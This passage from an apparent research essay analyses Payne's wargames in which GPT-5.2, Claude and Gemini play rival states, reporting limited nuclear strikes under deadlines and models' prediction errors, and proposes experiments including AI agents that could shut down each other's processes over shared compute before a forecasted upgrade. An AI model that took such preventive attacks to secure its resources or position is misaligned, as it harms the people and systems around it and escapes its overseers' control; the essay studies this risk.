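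Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline between 12 and 20 turns in, and the state that was ahead at that point would win. GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, partly because it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

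In one game, the rivals competed for mining rights that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 was in a position like that of a declining agent, since it foresaw a loss that it could prevent only by acting at once. This fits Levy's observation that a state with little time left has fewer alternatives to force. But the deadline did not make the rival stronger, and the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, both sides were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. However, GPT-5.2 also escalated in the two milder scenarios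 with deadlines, the mining dispute and a territorial standoff, and won all four of those games, so the alarming scenarios are probably not the whole explanation.

### A decline that existed only in the story

Two of Payne's scenarios explicitly described a power transition between a rising challenger and a declining hegemon. He reports that arguments for acting before the balance shifted appeared in all of these games. Claude, playing the declining state, wrote that it could not risk looking weak in front of other powers. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its power-transition games and never went further than a limited nuclear strike.

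The decline existed only in the story, so this is weaker evidence of a preventive motive than it looks. No rule in the simulation made the challenger stronger from turn to turn, and the two states' forces changed only through combat, so a model would have lost nothing by waiting. The instructions also supplied much of the reasoning. The hegemon's instructions included the claim that backing down would set off challenges around the world, and Claude's explanations refer to an instruction that the opportunity might not come again.

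The rising side was also aggressive, which the bargaining theory does not predict. In one game between two copies of Claude, the challenger was close to defeat by turn 5 but won two turns later by threatening its rival's cities. A challenger that really expected to grow stronger would have had reason to avoid that gamble. These models were acting out a familiar story about rising and falling powers, in which both sides act aggressively.

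No model chose any of the eight actions that made a concession, but the scoring gave models no reason to. The two states were fighting over territory that one could gain only if the other lost it, and a model could not give something up now in return for a better settlement later. Peaceful bargaining depends on concessions, so their absence would be alarming if the scoring had rewarded them.

### How well the models predicted each other

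Payne gave each action a number, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and compared the models' predictions with what their rivals did. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression and Gemini too much.

These errors can be serious even though they are small on a 1,000-point scale, because the scale is uneven. A formal protest counts as 3 points and a full-scale conventional assault as 80, so a model that predicted a protest and faced an assault would be off by only 77 points, less than the average error. Payne also found some of the worst mistakes just before deadlines. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and predicted that GPT-5.2 would respond with a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might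 be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

The models predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep behaving as it had when it had time to spare, even after its incentives had changed. A forecast of power could fail in a similar way if it extended a rival's past progress and missed a reason for the rival to change course. However, the models only had to predict a rival's next move, not how strong the rival would become.

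The 21 games covered seven scenarios, an average of three games each, which is too few to measure any model's behavior precisely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which Payne expected might behave differently.

### An experiment that would vary the forecast

None of these experiments varies how accurately a player can forecast a rival's growth. Testing whether better foresight causes preventive war requires comparing players with more and less accurate forecasts, which a modified version of the game by Abbink and colleagues could do.

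Suppose that A and B again divide 10 tokens in each of two stages, but B, the declining agent, makes the offers. A fight costs each side 3 tokens, cancels any earlier division and gives the winner 20. If B attacks in the first stage, it has an 80 percent chance of winning and gets 13 tokens on average. If it doesn't attack, A may grow before the second stage, when A can reject B's offer and fight. If A grows, it would win 70 percent of the time and get 11 tokens on average from fighting, so B could keep at most 9 of the 20. If A doesn't grow, B can keep 19. B should therefore attack if it thinks A is more than 60 percent likely to grow.

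B receives a forecast before it decides. The experimenter sets how often the forecast is correct, from 50 percent (a coin toss) to 100 percent, and tells both agents. The chance of growth is one quarter in half of the games and three quarters in the rest. A calculating B should then attack at the rates in the earlier table of forecasts.

The actual pattern of growth has to be the same at every level of forecast accuracy, so that only the forecast differs. Before B chooses, the experimenter should also ask it how likely it thinks growth is. Otherwise a B that misread the forecast would look the same as one that understood it and held back.

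Further versions of the experiment would show why any effect occurs. If A could make a binding promise, better forecasts should no longer lead to attacks. If they still did, something other than the commitment problem would be causing them. If A could choose whether to grow, the experimenter could compare the effect of a forecast with the effect of detecting an investment already under way. Such detection should deter A. Telling B that the forecast is more accurate than it is would test the danger of overconfidence.

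Such an experiment costs little to run with language models, so it can include enough games to detect the small differences predicted in some cases. When growth is unlikely, for example, the attack rate is predicted to fall only from 30 to 25 percent as accuracy rises from 90 to 100 percent. Reliably telling those rates apart takes about 1,250 games at each level of accuracy. The games should use many different descriptions, since results from a single prompt might depend on its wording. Most of the descriptions should not mention war, rising powers or hegemons.

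### What role-play can show about agents with real stakes

A language model that plays a president loses nothing when the president's country is destroyed. Its goals are assigned, and it may treat the exercise as a story in which a dramatic move is appropriate. Payne's descriptions of the leaders encouraged this by calling one of them unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Some models then cited their reputation for unpredictability as a reason for their actions.

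Payne answers this kind of objection by pointing out that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the results. This is a good argument that the models have tendencies of their own, but those could be tendencies in how they play such roles. The results don't show that a model would act the same way to protect its own access to hardware.

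The models' explanations have similar limits. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing, and some patterns suggest the reasoning affected the choice. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. Chupilkin likewise treats the written reasoning as a record of what the models presented as relevant, not as a view into their minds.

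Role-play is much better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would attack in earnest. These models can work backward from a known end, recognize an argument for striking early, and act on it, so a developer could not rely on a model failing to understand its situation. Role-play could overstate how often a model would attack, because a fictional war may invite recklessness. It could also understate it, because an agent with lasting goals of its own would have more to gain from a preventive attack than one playing a part for 40 turns.

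Researchers could narrow the gap by giving the agents something to lose. Two agents could share a real computing budget inside a sealed test environment, each with a long programming task to finish. Each could shut down the other's processes, but doing so would set both back. One would be due for an upgrade, which the other could forecast more or less accurately. The agents would still have a stake only because they had been assigned a task, but an attack would affect their work instead of an imaginary country.
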